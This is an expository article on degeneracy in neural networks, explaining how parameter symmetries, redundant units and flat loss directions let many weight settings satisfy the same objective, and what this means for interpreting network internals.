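# Degenerate optima: why many internal configurations of a neural network satisfy the same objective

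## What does an objective leave open about a network's internals?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers until the function performs a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. Many different settings of the numbers usually perform the task equally well. Researchers call this degeneracy, and it limits what anyone can conclude about a network's internals from the task it performs.

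### Weights, hidden units and loss

The adjustable numbers are the *weights* of the connections between simple units. Each unit multiplies the output of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Input units hold the data, output units hold the answer, and *hidden units* lie between them. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which described the training scheme that most networks still use, describes hidden units as those "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task".

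The task enters training through a single number. Rumelhart and colleagues compared each output y with the desired output d and summed half the squared differences over all output units and all training cases:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

A network's *objective* is the quantity it optimises, or is assumed to optimise. If lower is better, as with E, the objective is called a *loss*. Training by gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect E, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers E. An *optimum* is a setting of the weights that makes the loss as low as possible. The formula for E does not include the activity of the hidden units, which affects E only through the outputs.

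One of the networks in the 1986 paper illustrates how much an objective can leave open. It had six input units, each on or off, two hidden units and one output unit, and its task was to detect whether the six inputs formed a mirror-symmetric pattern. It learned a solution after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign on mirror-image inputs, so that any symmetric pattern cancelled to zero, and the three sizes stood in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. That ratio guarantees that no asymmetric pattern cancels. But 3 : 5 : 6 guarantees it too, because no way of adding and subtracting some or all of these numbers gives zero, and so do countless other ratios, so 1 : 2 : 4 is a property of this one solution rather than of how networks detect symmetry in general.

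### From an assumed objective to a claim about internals

Researchers often make this kind of report. They assume that a system, such as a brain circuit, optimises a certain objective. They then find an optimum, by training a network or solving equations, and present its internals as the way the system works. A *readout* is any quantity that a researcher computes from a network's internals and reports as a finding, such as a weight, a score for how similarly the network responds to two inputs, or a circuit, meaning a small set of units and connections that does an identifiable part of the job.

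The assumed objective may be wrong. Even if it is right, the calculation returns one optimum, and a different optimum might have given a different readout.

In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks from different random starting points. Each had 100 model neurons that fed back on one another. A brief cue specified which of four frequency bands the neurons' average activity should oscillate in. The loss depended only on the share of the output's power in that band, so it did not constrain any single neuron or the size of the oscillation. In all 20 networks, the slowest rhythm (theta, 4–7 Hz) had a largely separate population of neurons. The three faster rhythms shared neurons to different degrees in different networks, and the mechanism for switching between a given pair of rhythms also varied. Studying one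 network would not have shown which of these features were stable across runs. Twenty runs of one training procedure are still only a sample, so a pattern common to all of them might not hold in a solution that the procedure rarely finds.

### The solution set and its tolerance

To ask what holds in every solution, one first has to fix what counts as a solution. Write θ for all the weights together, L(θ) for the loss and L_min for the lowest achievable loss. The *solution set* for a tolerance ε is

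S(ε) = { θ : L(θ) ≤ L_min + ε }

and an *alternative optimum* is any member of this set other than the one at hand. A readout is *identifiable* if it takes one value across the whole set. An identifiable readout follows from the objective and the design of the network, whichever solution training happened to find.

The tolerance is there because training seldom reaches the exact minimum of the loss, and researchers seldom need it to. In one task, Rumelhart and colleagues counted the error as zero once the output units that should be on had passed 0.8 and those that should be off had dropped below 0.2. Yamaguti and Nakamura stopped training when the loss fell below 10⁻⁶, or after 50,000 steps. A looser tolerance allows more solutions, so a readout that is identifiable at one tolerance may not be at another.

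Members of a solution set can also agree with one another more or less closely. From the strictest relation to the loosest:

- Two weight settings are *exactly equivalent* if they give the same output on every possible input.
- They may give the same output on all the data in use, and differ on other inputs.
- They are *equally good* if their losses agree within the tolerance, whatever their outputs on single inputs.

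Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey changes to the weights that preserve a network's function, its output on particular data, or its loss, and work out how the three are related. A change that preserves the function also preserves the output on the data, and a change that preserves the output on the data also preserves the loss. The converses are false. Suppose the corner pixel of every training image is black and so has the value zero. The weights on that pixel always multiply zero, so changing them alters no output on the training data, but the network will respond differently to an image with a bright corner. Two networks can also have the same loss but different outputs on the data. For example, two classifiers may each get one image in a thousand wrong, but err on different images.

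The survey also covers networks with the same average loss over the distribution the data come from. Two such networks should perform about equally well on fresh data of the same kind, but not necessarily on other kinds of data. Ordinary testing on held-out examples therefore does little to tell them apart.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network with a hidden unit already shows most of this. It has one input x, one hidden unit with activity w·x, and one output:

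f(x) = a·w·x

There is no non-linear function. Let the target be 2x and let the inputs have a mean square of 1. The loss is the average of ½(awx − 2x)², which is ½(aw − 2)² times the mean of x², and hence

L(a, w) = ½(aw − 2)²

The loss is zero exactly when aw = 2. Plotted with a on one axis and w on the other, the optima form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. A few of its points:

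| a | w | hidden activity at x = 3 | output at x = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| −1 | −2 | −6 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 600 | 6 |

So w can be any number except zero, and neither its size nor its sign is identifiable. The product aw is identifiable because it is always 2. A researcher whose trained network had w = 0.5 and a = 4 might report that the network damps its input early and amplifies it late. A colleague whose network had w = 4 and a = 0.5 would report the reverse. Both reports would accurately describe the networks they were based on, but it would be a mistake to attribute either pattern to the task.

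The hyperbola is the simplest case of a general pattern. Zhao and colleagues note that in a linear network with two layers of weights, W₁ and then W₂, if one pair of weight matrices is optimal, so is every pair (W₂g⁻¹, gW₁) with g an invertible matrix, because g and its inverse cancel in the product. With one weight per layer, g is just a non-zero number c, and the change takes (a, w) to (a/c, cw). Starting from (1, 2), a suitable c reaches every point on the hyperbola, so all the exact optima are rescalings of one another. Zhao and colleagues call parameters "identifiable up to" a group of such changes when the changes connect all weight settings that give the same function. This network doesn't quite qualify, because (0, 5) and (5, 0) both give the function that is zero everywhere, but no rescaling turns one into the other.

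A positive tolerance widens the hyperbola into a band. With ε = 0.005, the solution set contains every pair whose product is from 1.9 to 2.1. A network with product 1.9 and one with product 2.1 have the same loss but compute different functions, so they are equally good though not exactly equivalent. Strictly speaking, the product is no longer identifiable either, but it stays within √(2ε) of 2, and that interval shrinks to a point as ε goes to 0. The weight w can still be any non-zero number, however small ε is.

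Training nevertheless ends at one pair, and the starting weights determine which. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a changes at the rate −(aw − 2)w and w at the rate −(aw − 2)a, so a² − w² stays constant. A run that starts at a = 1.75 and w = 0.25 has a² − w² = 3 and must end at (2, 1). If the two starting values are swapped, the run ends at (1, 2). The final w therefore depends on the starting point, which the objective does not specify.

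### Metabolism, and the biological idea of degeneracy

Biologists met the same difficulty in studying metabolism. Flux balance analysis, whose foundations date from the 1980s, calculates the rates (fluxes) of the chemical reactions in a cell. *Constraint-based stoichiometric modelling from single organisms to microbial communities* (Gottstein, Olivier and colleagues, 2016) derives the method from first principles. In steady growth, a cell must produce each intermediate chemical as fast as it consumes it, which gives one linear equation per chemical. There are typically more reactions than chemicals, so the equations alone do not determine the fluxes. The modeller therefore sets upper and lower limits on each flux, assumes an objective, typically maximal growth, and computes fluxes that optimise it.

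Usually several sets of fluxes are optimal. If two parallel routes lead from sugar to the same building block, and there are ten units of sugar to process, any split between the routes gives the same growth. The flux through one route can be anything from zero to ten, just as w can vary in the two-weight network, while the total is fixed, as aw is. *Integration of metabolomics data into metabolic networks*, a 2015 review, describes two standard responses. Modellers can examine the alternatives, for instance by flux variability analysis, which finds the smallest and largest value of each flux at the optimum. Or they can add a second objective, such as minimising the total flux, and apply it to the solutions that already satisfy the first. The second objective is an extra assumption that needs its own support, and it may still leave more than one answer. In the two-weight network, minimising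 a² + w² among the optima leaves two solutions, one with both weights equal to √2 and the other with both equal to −√2.

In the models of the bacterium *E. coli* and of yeast in *Estimating Metabolic Fluxes Using a Maximum Network Flexibility Paradigm*, also from 2015, assuming maximal growth narrowed the possible ranges of the fluxes to between 10% and 30% of their width without that assumption. But the measured growth rates were only 60% to 80% of the computed maximum, and at those rates the space of alternatives is considerably larger. An analysis that assumes the exact optimum can therefore make the internals look better determined than they are. Gottstein and colleagues also point to poor predictions when nutrients are plentiful, since cells then favour wasteful strategies such as fermentation.

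The word degeneracy came into this discussion from a different part of biology. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. The genetic code is the standard example, because several three-letter DNA sequences can encode the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally argued that degeneracy is found throughout living things, from genes to populations. For neural networks, *degeneracy* means that many internal configurations have the same value of the objective.

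The properties of the same identifiable neuron vary considerably from one animal to the next, so Marder and Taylor (2011) argued in *Multiple models to capture the variability in biological neurons and networks* that modellers should stop looking for one generic model of a circuit. They recommended building a population of models with different internals and similar behaviour, as earlier work had done for a small rhythm-generating circuit in crabs and their relatives. Such a population can also reveal how one component compensates for another, as a compensates for w. A single best-fitting model would hide this compensation.

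### Where the multiplicity comes from

In trained networks the alternatives have four main sources, which often occur together:

- A *parameter symmetry* is a transformation of the weights that leaves the function unchanged on every input. Rescaling a against w is one. Exchanging two hidden units of the same kind, along with all their connections, is another.
- A *redundant unit* is a hidden unit that one could remove, or merge with others, without changing the function, after adjusting the remaining weights. If two hidden units always have the same activity, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, and any division of that sum between them gives the same outputs.
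- A *flat direction* is a direction in weight space along which the loss barely changes near a solution. Continuous rescaling is the extreme case, where the loss does not change at all. Along other flat directions the function itself shifts a little, and the networks are equally good without being exactly equivalent.
- Networks can also arrive at distinct algorithms, meaning that they reach the same score through different intermediate computations. The rhythm-switching networks point this way: some switched between a given pair of rhythms by handing over to other neurons, while others kept much the same neurons active and shifted their average level of activity.

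## Which changes to the weights leave the function exactly the same?

If two weight settings are exactly equivalent, no amount of data can show which of them a task calls for. Most of the changes that connect such settings are simple enough to check by hand in a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The sum runs over the hidden units. Unit j has incoming weights wⱼ, an outgoing weight aⱼ and a *bias* bⱼ, a constant that it adds before applying the *activation function* σ. All the units share σ, which is fixed and non-linear. Biases count as weights here because training adjusts them too. A deep network contains several such pairs of adjacent layers and, as Zhao and colleagues note, inherits the symmetries of each pair.

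### Reordering units and flipping signs

The order of the terms in a sum does not matter. Two hidden units can therefore trade places, as long as each takes its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight with it. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, give the proof in one line. Leave out the biases, write W₁ for the incoming weights and W₂ for the outgoing ones, and let P be a matrix that reorders the units. Then

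W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

The first step works because σ applies the same function to every unit, so reordering the units before or after σ gives the same result. The second works because Pᵀ undoes P.

The units in a layer of n can be reordered in n! ways without changing the function. Each layer of a deep network can be reordered independently, so two hidden layers of ten units each give (10!)², or about 13 trillion, equivalent settings. This symmetry holds for any activation function that all units share. In *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, Shen (2023) removes it by ordering the units from largest bias to smallest. The settings in this order fill 1/n! of the volume of weight space but still express every function the network can compute. A researcher loses little to this symmetry, since the presence of an edge-detecting unit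 may be a fact about the task even though the unit's position in the layer is not.

Sign flips need a particular kind of activation function. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is *odd*, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight all change sign, the two minus signs cancel:

(−a)·tanh(−z) = a·tanh(z)

Each unit's sign can flip independently, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. Combined with the n! reorderings, this gives a layer of n tanh units n!·2ⁿ equivalent settings. For n = 3 that is 6 × 8 = 48, and for n = 10 it is about 3.7 billion. These are all distinct unless some units are redundant. We therefore cannot identify, from the function alone, whether a particular tanh unit becomes more or less active when a certain feature appears.

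Shen lists the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), as having no sign-flip symmetry, but adds that a bias can compensate for the flip. Suppose a unit has outgoing weight a. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), flipping the signs of a and of the unit's incoming weights and bias lowers the output by a for every input. Adding a to the bias of the output unit restores the function.

### Rescaling

The most common activation function in modern networks of this kind is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. So the change

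(w, b, a) → (cw, cb, a/c)

leaves the function as it was. Reordering and sign flips jump between isolated points. But c can take any positive value, so each ReLU unit adds a continuous direction along which nothing happens to the output. The linear network with two weights also allowed negative c, but a ReLU does not, because a negative factor would turn the unit on where it had been off.

The rescaling does not change the products a·w or the boundary w·x + b = 0 at which the unit switches on. The same images therefore activate the unit, but the strength of its response to them changes. Rescaling also changes how steeply the loss rises around a solution.

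Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, measure how much these symmetries reduce what a network can express. They estimate how long a finite list of functions must be for everything a given ReLU network can compute, with weights below some fixed size, to lie within a distance ε of an entry. If the symmetries are ignored, the estimate is about ε⁻ˢ entries, where S is the number of weights. Counting equivalent settings only once replaces S in the exponent with S − H, where H is the number of hidden units, and divides the length of the list by the number of reorderings. For one hidden layer, they prove that no list can be shorter by more than a constant factor. With 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, S is 1,201, S − H is 1,101, and the divisor is 100! (100 factorial).

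Zhao and colleagues catalogue the symmetries of other standard components. Batch normalisation subtracts a unit's mean over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. The division cancels any positive factor in the incoming weights, so those weights can be rescaled without changing any others. The softmax function, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the last layer receives 512 numbers, that vector has 512 entries, all of which can be chosen freely.

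Most of these cases follow one rule. If two invertible matrices A and B satisfy σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z, then changing W₁ to AW₁ and W₂ to W₂B⁻¹ preserves the function. The activation function decides which matrices qualify:

| Activation function | Matrices A that qualify | Equivalent settings for n units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| shared by all units, otherwise arbitrary | reorderings | n! points |
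| tanh | reorderings with sign flips | n!·2ⁿ points |
| ReLU | reorderings with positive rescaling | n! pieces, each with n free dimensions |
| none (linear network) | all invertible matrices | n² free dimensions |

The symmetries thus result from how people design networks, and a different design can remove them. Before training, Lim and colleagues fixed a few incoming weights of each unit at random values, with a different pattern of fixed weights for each unit so that no two units were interchangeable. They proved that a version of this design has no reordering symmetry. They believe, but have not proved, that the fixed weights also remove the rescaling symmetry.

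### Attention heads

Language models rely on *attention*, through which the computation at one word draws on the other words of the text. An attention head holds four weight matrices. It represents each word as a row of numbers x, and multiplies x by W_Q to get a *query* and by W_K to get a *key*. In a head of size 64, both have 64 entries. The score that determines how much word i attends to word j is the inner product of query i and key j, divided by √64 = 8:

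sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ / 8

Now take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M. Replace W_Q by W_Q·M, and W_K by W_K·M^(−T), where M^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse of M. The product in the middle becomes

(W_Q M)(W_K M^(−T))ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

and every score is as before. Zhao and colleagues describe this symmetry for attention in general. M has 64² = 4,096 entries, and almost any choice of them gives an invertible matrix, so the queries and keys of one head have 4,096 free dimensions.

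The other two matrices behave in the same way. The head multiplies each word by W_V to get a *value*, averages the values with weights that depend on the scores, and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O. Only the product W_V W_O affects the result. Changing W_V to W_V·N and W_O to N⁻¹·W_O leaves that product unchanged, which adds another 4,096 dimensions.

A model with 12 layers of 12 such heads therefore has 144 × 8,192 = 1,179,648 dimensions along which its weights can change without changing its function. If each word enters as 768 numbers, that is about 4% of the number of weights in the heads. Reordering the heads within a layer also leaves the function unchanged. A claim about a single entry of a query vector depends on M, which is arbitrary, but a claim about W_Q W_Kᵀ or W_V W_O does not.

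Many language models use rotary position encoding, which removes most of the freedom in the queries and keys. It groups the 64 entries of each query and key into 32 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the word's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score for two words contains W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between them. Replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K M⁻ᵀ changes this to W_Q M R M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ. Unless W_Q or W_K is rank-deficient, the scores stay the same only if MR = RM at every distance.

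A matrix that commutes with 32 rotations of different speeds cannot mix one pair of entries with another. Within a pair, it can only turn the two entries by some angle and stretch them by a common factor. The key pair then turns by the same angle as the query pair and shrinks by the factor that stretched it. Two free numbers for each of 32 pairs make 64 free dimensions, down from 4,096. Rotary encoding does not act on the values and outputs, so they keep all 4,096.

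### Splitting one unit into two

Redundant units extend the solution set in a different way. Suppose the smallest network for some task has one hidden unit and computes aσ(wx), with w = 1 and a = 2. Suppose also that σ has no sign or scaling symmetry and that these are the only weights that solve the task with one unit. The solution set is then a single point in the plane of the two weights.

Give the network a second hidden unit, and the point becomes three lines. In each row below, t can be any number:

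| | w₁ | w₂ | a₁ | a₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both units share the work | 1 | 1 | t | 2 − t |
| unit 2 is idle | 1 | t | 2 | 0 |
| unit 1 is idle | t | 1 | 0 | 2 |

On the first line, the two units are copies of each other, so outgoing weights of 1 and 1 give the same function as 100 and −98. On the other lines, one unit does not affect the output, so its incoming weight can take any value.

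The lines meet, so the two units can exchange roles along a continuous path without changing the output. When unit 2 is idle, its incoming weight can move to 1, which makes it a copy of unit 1. The outgoing weight can then shift gradually from unit 1 to unit 2, with the sum kept at 2. Unit 1 is now idle, and its incoming weight can take any value. Without a spare unit, reordering the units requires a jump between separate points.

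Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, worked out the general case for one hidden layer. Units with identical incoming weights fall into two kinds of group:

- *Duplicates* do the work of one unit together. Their outgoing weights add up to the outgoing weight that this unit would have had.
- In a *cancelling group* the outgoing weights add up to zero, so the group contributes nothing. A unit with an outgoing weight of zero is a cancelling group of one.

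Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) add constant units to this list in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. A constant unit's incoming weights are all zero, so it outputs the same number for every input, and other constants in the network can offset that number.

Cancelling groups can mislead anyone who records hidden activity. Every unit in a group may respond strongly to the inputs and have large outgoing weights, even though deleting the whole group would leave the network's function unchanged. These groups also change how similar the hidden responses to two inputs look.

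Trained networks do end up in such configurations. Şimşek and colleagues generated data with a network of four hidden units, then trained 50 networks of ten hidden units on that data. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of their 500 hidden units was either a copy of one of the four original units or a member of a cancelling group. Among the units in cancelling groups, 34 had an outgoing weight of zero and 54 belonged to cancelling pairs. The data in this experiment had no noise, and the minimal width was known. For a real task, nobody knows how many units the smallest adequate network would have, so it is much harder to tell which units are surplus.

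### How many solutions surplus width adds

Şimşek and colleagues also counted the pieces of the solution set, assuming that the smallest network with zero loss has r hidden units and only one solution apart from reordering the units. At that width, the solution set consists of r! isolated points. In a wider network with m units, it consists of T(r, m) flat pieces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts), where T(r, m) depends on the number of ways to assign roles to the units.

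If r = 2 and m = 3, the network has two necessary units, A and B, and one extra unit. The extra unit either duplicates a necessary one, giving A, A, B or A, B, B with three arrangements each, or is idle, with six arrangements. So T(2, 3) = 12. For r = 3 and m = 4, there are 36 arrangements with a duplicate and 24 with an idle unit, 60 in total. For the experiment with four necessary units and ten available ones, the formula gives 20,479,560 pieces, compared with 24 points at the minimal width. In a network with several hidden layers, the total is the product of the numbers for each layer.

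One spare unit per hidden layer is enough to join the separate points into a single connected set, through the same kind of path that exchanged the two units above.

Surplus width also makes solutions easier to find. Splitting the units of a network that is too narrow for the task produces points in the wider network where the loss has zero slope but is not at its minimum, and training can stall near them. If the network has only a few spare units and r is large, these points far outnumber the pieces of the solution set. With many spare units, the pieces outnumber the points. In the experiments, networks with five hidden units, one more than necessary, reached zero loss from only a fraction of 50 random starting points, while networks with 45 did so consistently. The networks that train most reliably therefore also have the most internal configurations that compute the same function.

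### Linear groups in ReLU networks

ReLU units can cancel in one further way, because a ReLU and its mirror image differ by a straight line:

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

Two units with opposite incoming weights and biases, and with opposite outgoing weights, therefore together contribute a·z, which is linear because their bends cancel. Theiss and colleagues call such a set of units a linear group. Adding one linear group changes the function, but adding several at once can leave it unchanged if their linear contributions sum to zero.

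Their example is a function shaped like a tent, which rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Three ReLU units produce it:

ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The mirrored version computes the same function:

ReLU(−x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x + 1)

By the identity above, the outputs of the two networks differ by (x + 1) − 2x + (x − 1), which is zero. Both networks are as small as possible, because the tent has three bends and each unit supplies only one. Yet no reordering or positive rescaling turns one network into the other, since every incoming weight is positive in the first and negative in the second. Theiss and colleagues connect them through a wider network. They add six units to the first network, in three linear groups whose outputs sum to zero. Each original unit then cancels one of the added units, and removing these three pairs leaves the mirrored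 network.

At x = 2 both networks output zero. All three units are active in the first network, with activities 3, 2 and 1 that cancel in the output, but all three are inactive in the second. At x = −2 the pattern is reversed. A researcher would therefore find that the units respond to large positive inputs in the first network but not in the second, even though both are minimal solutions.

The tent depends on a coincidence. When each unit's incoming weight and bias are multiplied by its outgoing weight, both products sum to zero across the three units. Weights drawn at random would satisfy this with probability zero. A network with spare units doesn't need a coincidence, because the spare units can supply linear groups that balance one another.

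### When is the list complete?

A list of symmetries shows that many weight settings compute the same function, but there may be equivalent settings that the list doesn't cover. A claim that some readout is identifiable depends on ruling these out.

The oldest answer comes from Sussmann's *Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets with a given input-output map* (1992), which treats tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) and Deng and colleagues both summarise the result as showing that the function of such a network determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips. The 48 settings for three tanh units are therefore the only ones at that width that give the same function. Shen describes further work from the early 1990s which found that a tanh network's function determines even its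 architecture.

With redundant units, the best-known completeness result is that of Şimşek and colleagues. They prove that their flat pieces contain every solution with zero loss, under these conditions:

- The network has one hidden layer, and the smallest adequate network has a single solution apart from reordering.
- The loss averages over inputs from the whole input space. On a finite training set, other networks may fit the data and differ elsewhere.
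- The activation function is smooth and not zero at z = 0, and infinitely many of its even-numbered derivatives and of its odd-numbered derivatives are non-zero there.

The last condition excludes most familiar activation functions. Tanh fails it, and Şimşek and colleagues point out that the standard sigmoid and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, fail it too. They ran the experiment with ten hidden units on a mixture of sigmoid and softplus that satisfies the condition. Without the condition, the list of duplicates and cancelling groups would miss solutions, because sigmoid has its repaired sign flip and softplus has linear groups, as ReLU does.

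In a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, each unit bends the function along the boundary where it switches on. Theiss and colleagues prove that the symmetries on their list connect two such networks exactly when the networks have the same total bend at every boundary and the same linear remainder. The function determines both, because only the units with a given boundary can bend it there, but it does not determine how those units divide the bend among themselves. The listed symmetries therefore connect any two of these networks that agree on every input, although the route may pass through wider networks, as it did for the tent.

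Deep ReLU networks have no such list. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term *hidden symmetry* for any equivalence beyond reordering and rescaling, and describe four ways in which one can arise:

- A unit may never switch on. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a unit in a later layer whose incoming weights and bias are all negative stays silent on every input. Small changes to those weights have no effect.
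- Two units in consecutive layers may never be active together. The weight between them then makes no difference, since either there is nothing to pass on or the receiving unit is off.
- A later layer may output zero over a region in which earlier layers had computed something elaborate, and so erase the influence of the earlier weights.
- The activity that reaches a unit may be confined to a flat slice of the space available to it. One can then tilt the unit's weights around the slice without consequence. If two units always have equal activity, for instance, the next layer can shift weight from one to the other.

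To estimate how common this is, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick used the *functional dimension* of a weight setting, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the function. Each hidden unit uses up one dimension through rescaling, so the ceiling is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. A network with five inputs, three hidden layers of five units and one output has 95 weights in their set-up, and hence a ceiling of 80. A setting that falls short of the ceiling has additional directions in which the function stays the same. For each design they drew 5,000 random weight settings of the kind used to start training. These percentages reached the ceiling:

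| | 5 units per layer | 10 units per layer | 15 units per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 hidden layers | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 hidden layers | 1% | 3% | 5% |

In these tests, the number of inputs grew with the width. When it was fixed at five, wider networks reached the ceiling slightly less often. The method can underestimate the functional dimension but never overestimates it, so the true percentages may be somewhat higher. The networks were tiny and untrained, and Grigsby and colleagues leave open how training affects these results. The steep fall with depth is still a reason not to assume that reordering and rescaling account for all the freedom in a deep network.

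However, the same paper proves that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, a randomly chosen parameter setting has a positive probability of having no hidden symmetries.

In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) found that for some functions, the weight settings that produce the same function form separate pieces with no continuous path between them. They also found other functions with equivalent settings that the known symmetries cannot turn into one another.

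Deng and colleagues prove that reordering and positive rescaling are the only function-preserving changes to ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones, that follow a single smooth rule (technically, a quasianalytic map) applied to every weight setting. Hidden symmetries are consistent with this theorem because they depend on the weight setting. For example, the incoming weights of a silent unit can change freely only while the unit stays silent, and the same change to a network in which it fires would alter the output. Finding which settings are equivalent to a particular deep ReLU network therefore requires examining that network.

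## What do flat minima add to the exact symmetries?

A parameter symmetry preserves the output on every input. A low loss requires much less, so the solution set also contains networks that compute somewhat different functions with equally low loss. Near a trained network, these alternatives lie along flat directions, which researchers usually look for by measuring the curvature of the loss.

### The Hessian

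The *Hessian* H is the table of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. At a minimum all the slopes are zero, so a small change δ to the weights gives

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature along it. A step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ raises the loss by about ½μs². A direction is called sharp if its eigenvalue is large and flat if its eigenvalue is small. The directions with eigenvalue zero make up the *null space*.

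In the two-weight network f(x) = awx, with loss ½(aw − 2)², the second derivative at an optimum is w² with respect to a and a² with respect to w, and the mixed derivative is 2. The Hessian's eigenvalues are a² + w² and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (a, −w), which is tangent to the hyperbola of optima, so the null space here is exactly the direction in which the rescaling symmetry moves the weights. The other eigenvector, (w, a), is perpendicular to the hyperbola.

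| a | w | eigenvalues | step across the hyperbola that costs 0.005 in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √2 | √2 | 4 and 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 16.25 and 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 200 | about 40,000 and 0 | 0.0005 |

All three networks compute 2x.

### Why most directions are nearly flat

Suppose a network with one output fits every training example exactly, and the loss is the average of half the squared error. Let g be the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights on one example. The Hessian of the loss is then the average of ggᵀ over the examples, because the other term in the second derivative is proportional to the error, which is zero. Each example adds curvature in at most one direction, so with a million weights and a thousand examples, at least 999,000 of its eigenvalues are zero.

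Examples with similar g also curve the loss along nearly the same direction, so the curvature is concentrated in a few directions and the others are nearly flat. In the two-weight network, g is x·(w, a), so even a million examples produce only one sharp direction.

Real networks have no clear break between sharp and flat directions, so the number of flat directions depends on the threshold for calling a direction sharp. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) measured curvature in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, for each of its 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs (blocks of ordinary hidden units) at 154 points in training. Their loss was the change in the model's predictions on strings of nested brackets. As they lowered the threshold, the number of sharp directions kept rising,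 roughly fourfold for every tenfold reduction at the low end.

### Intrinsic dimension

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, counted the directions a solution needs rather than those it leaves free. Their toy problem has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten constraints leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the solution set, here 10.

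Nobody can do this subtraction for a real network, so Li and colleagues trained networks inside random slices of weight space. They fixed the starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with d columns, then set the weights to θ₀ + Pz and trained only the d numbers in z. When d is small, the slice will almost certainly miss the solution set, just as a random line in space misses a given wire. They raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance of one trained without this restriction.

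A network with 199,210 weights needed only about 750 trainable dimensions, its intrinsic dimension, to classify handwritten digits. Across 20 networks of different depths and widths, the number of weights varied 24-fold but the intrinsic dimension varied only 1.33-fold, so nearly every added weight added a free dimension to the set of solutions.

Exact symmetries explain little of this freedom. The digit network had two hidden layers of 200 units. If these are ReLUs, rescaling accounts for 400 of the 198,460 dimensions that the network did not need. Shifting all the softmax scores together accounts for another 201, which leaves almost 198,000. Some of these may come from pixels that are always black or from hidden symmetries. Moving along others presumably changes the function too little to spoil the accuracy.

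The 750 is the number of dimensions a slice must have to reliably hit the solution set. It is not a strict count of constraints, because a solution set with a positive tolerance has some thickness in every direction. When Li and colleagues required performance indistinguishable from the fully trained network's, the estimates varied widely and sometimes came close to the total number of weights.

Adapting a trained network takes even fewer dimensions. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) cite a 2021 result in which 200 numbers were enough to adapt a language model with 335 million weights to a new task, again at 90% of full performance. They add that it is unclear how this figure relates to the freedom in the original model.

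### Sharpness is not a property of the function

Since the 1990s, many researchers have held that networks at flat minima generalise better to new data. The intuition is that a solution that still works after small changes to its weights cannot depend on fine details of the training set. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the common measures of flatness cannot support this claim for ReLU networks, because rescaling changes the measured flatness without changing the function.

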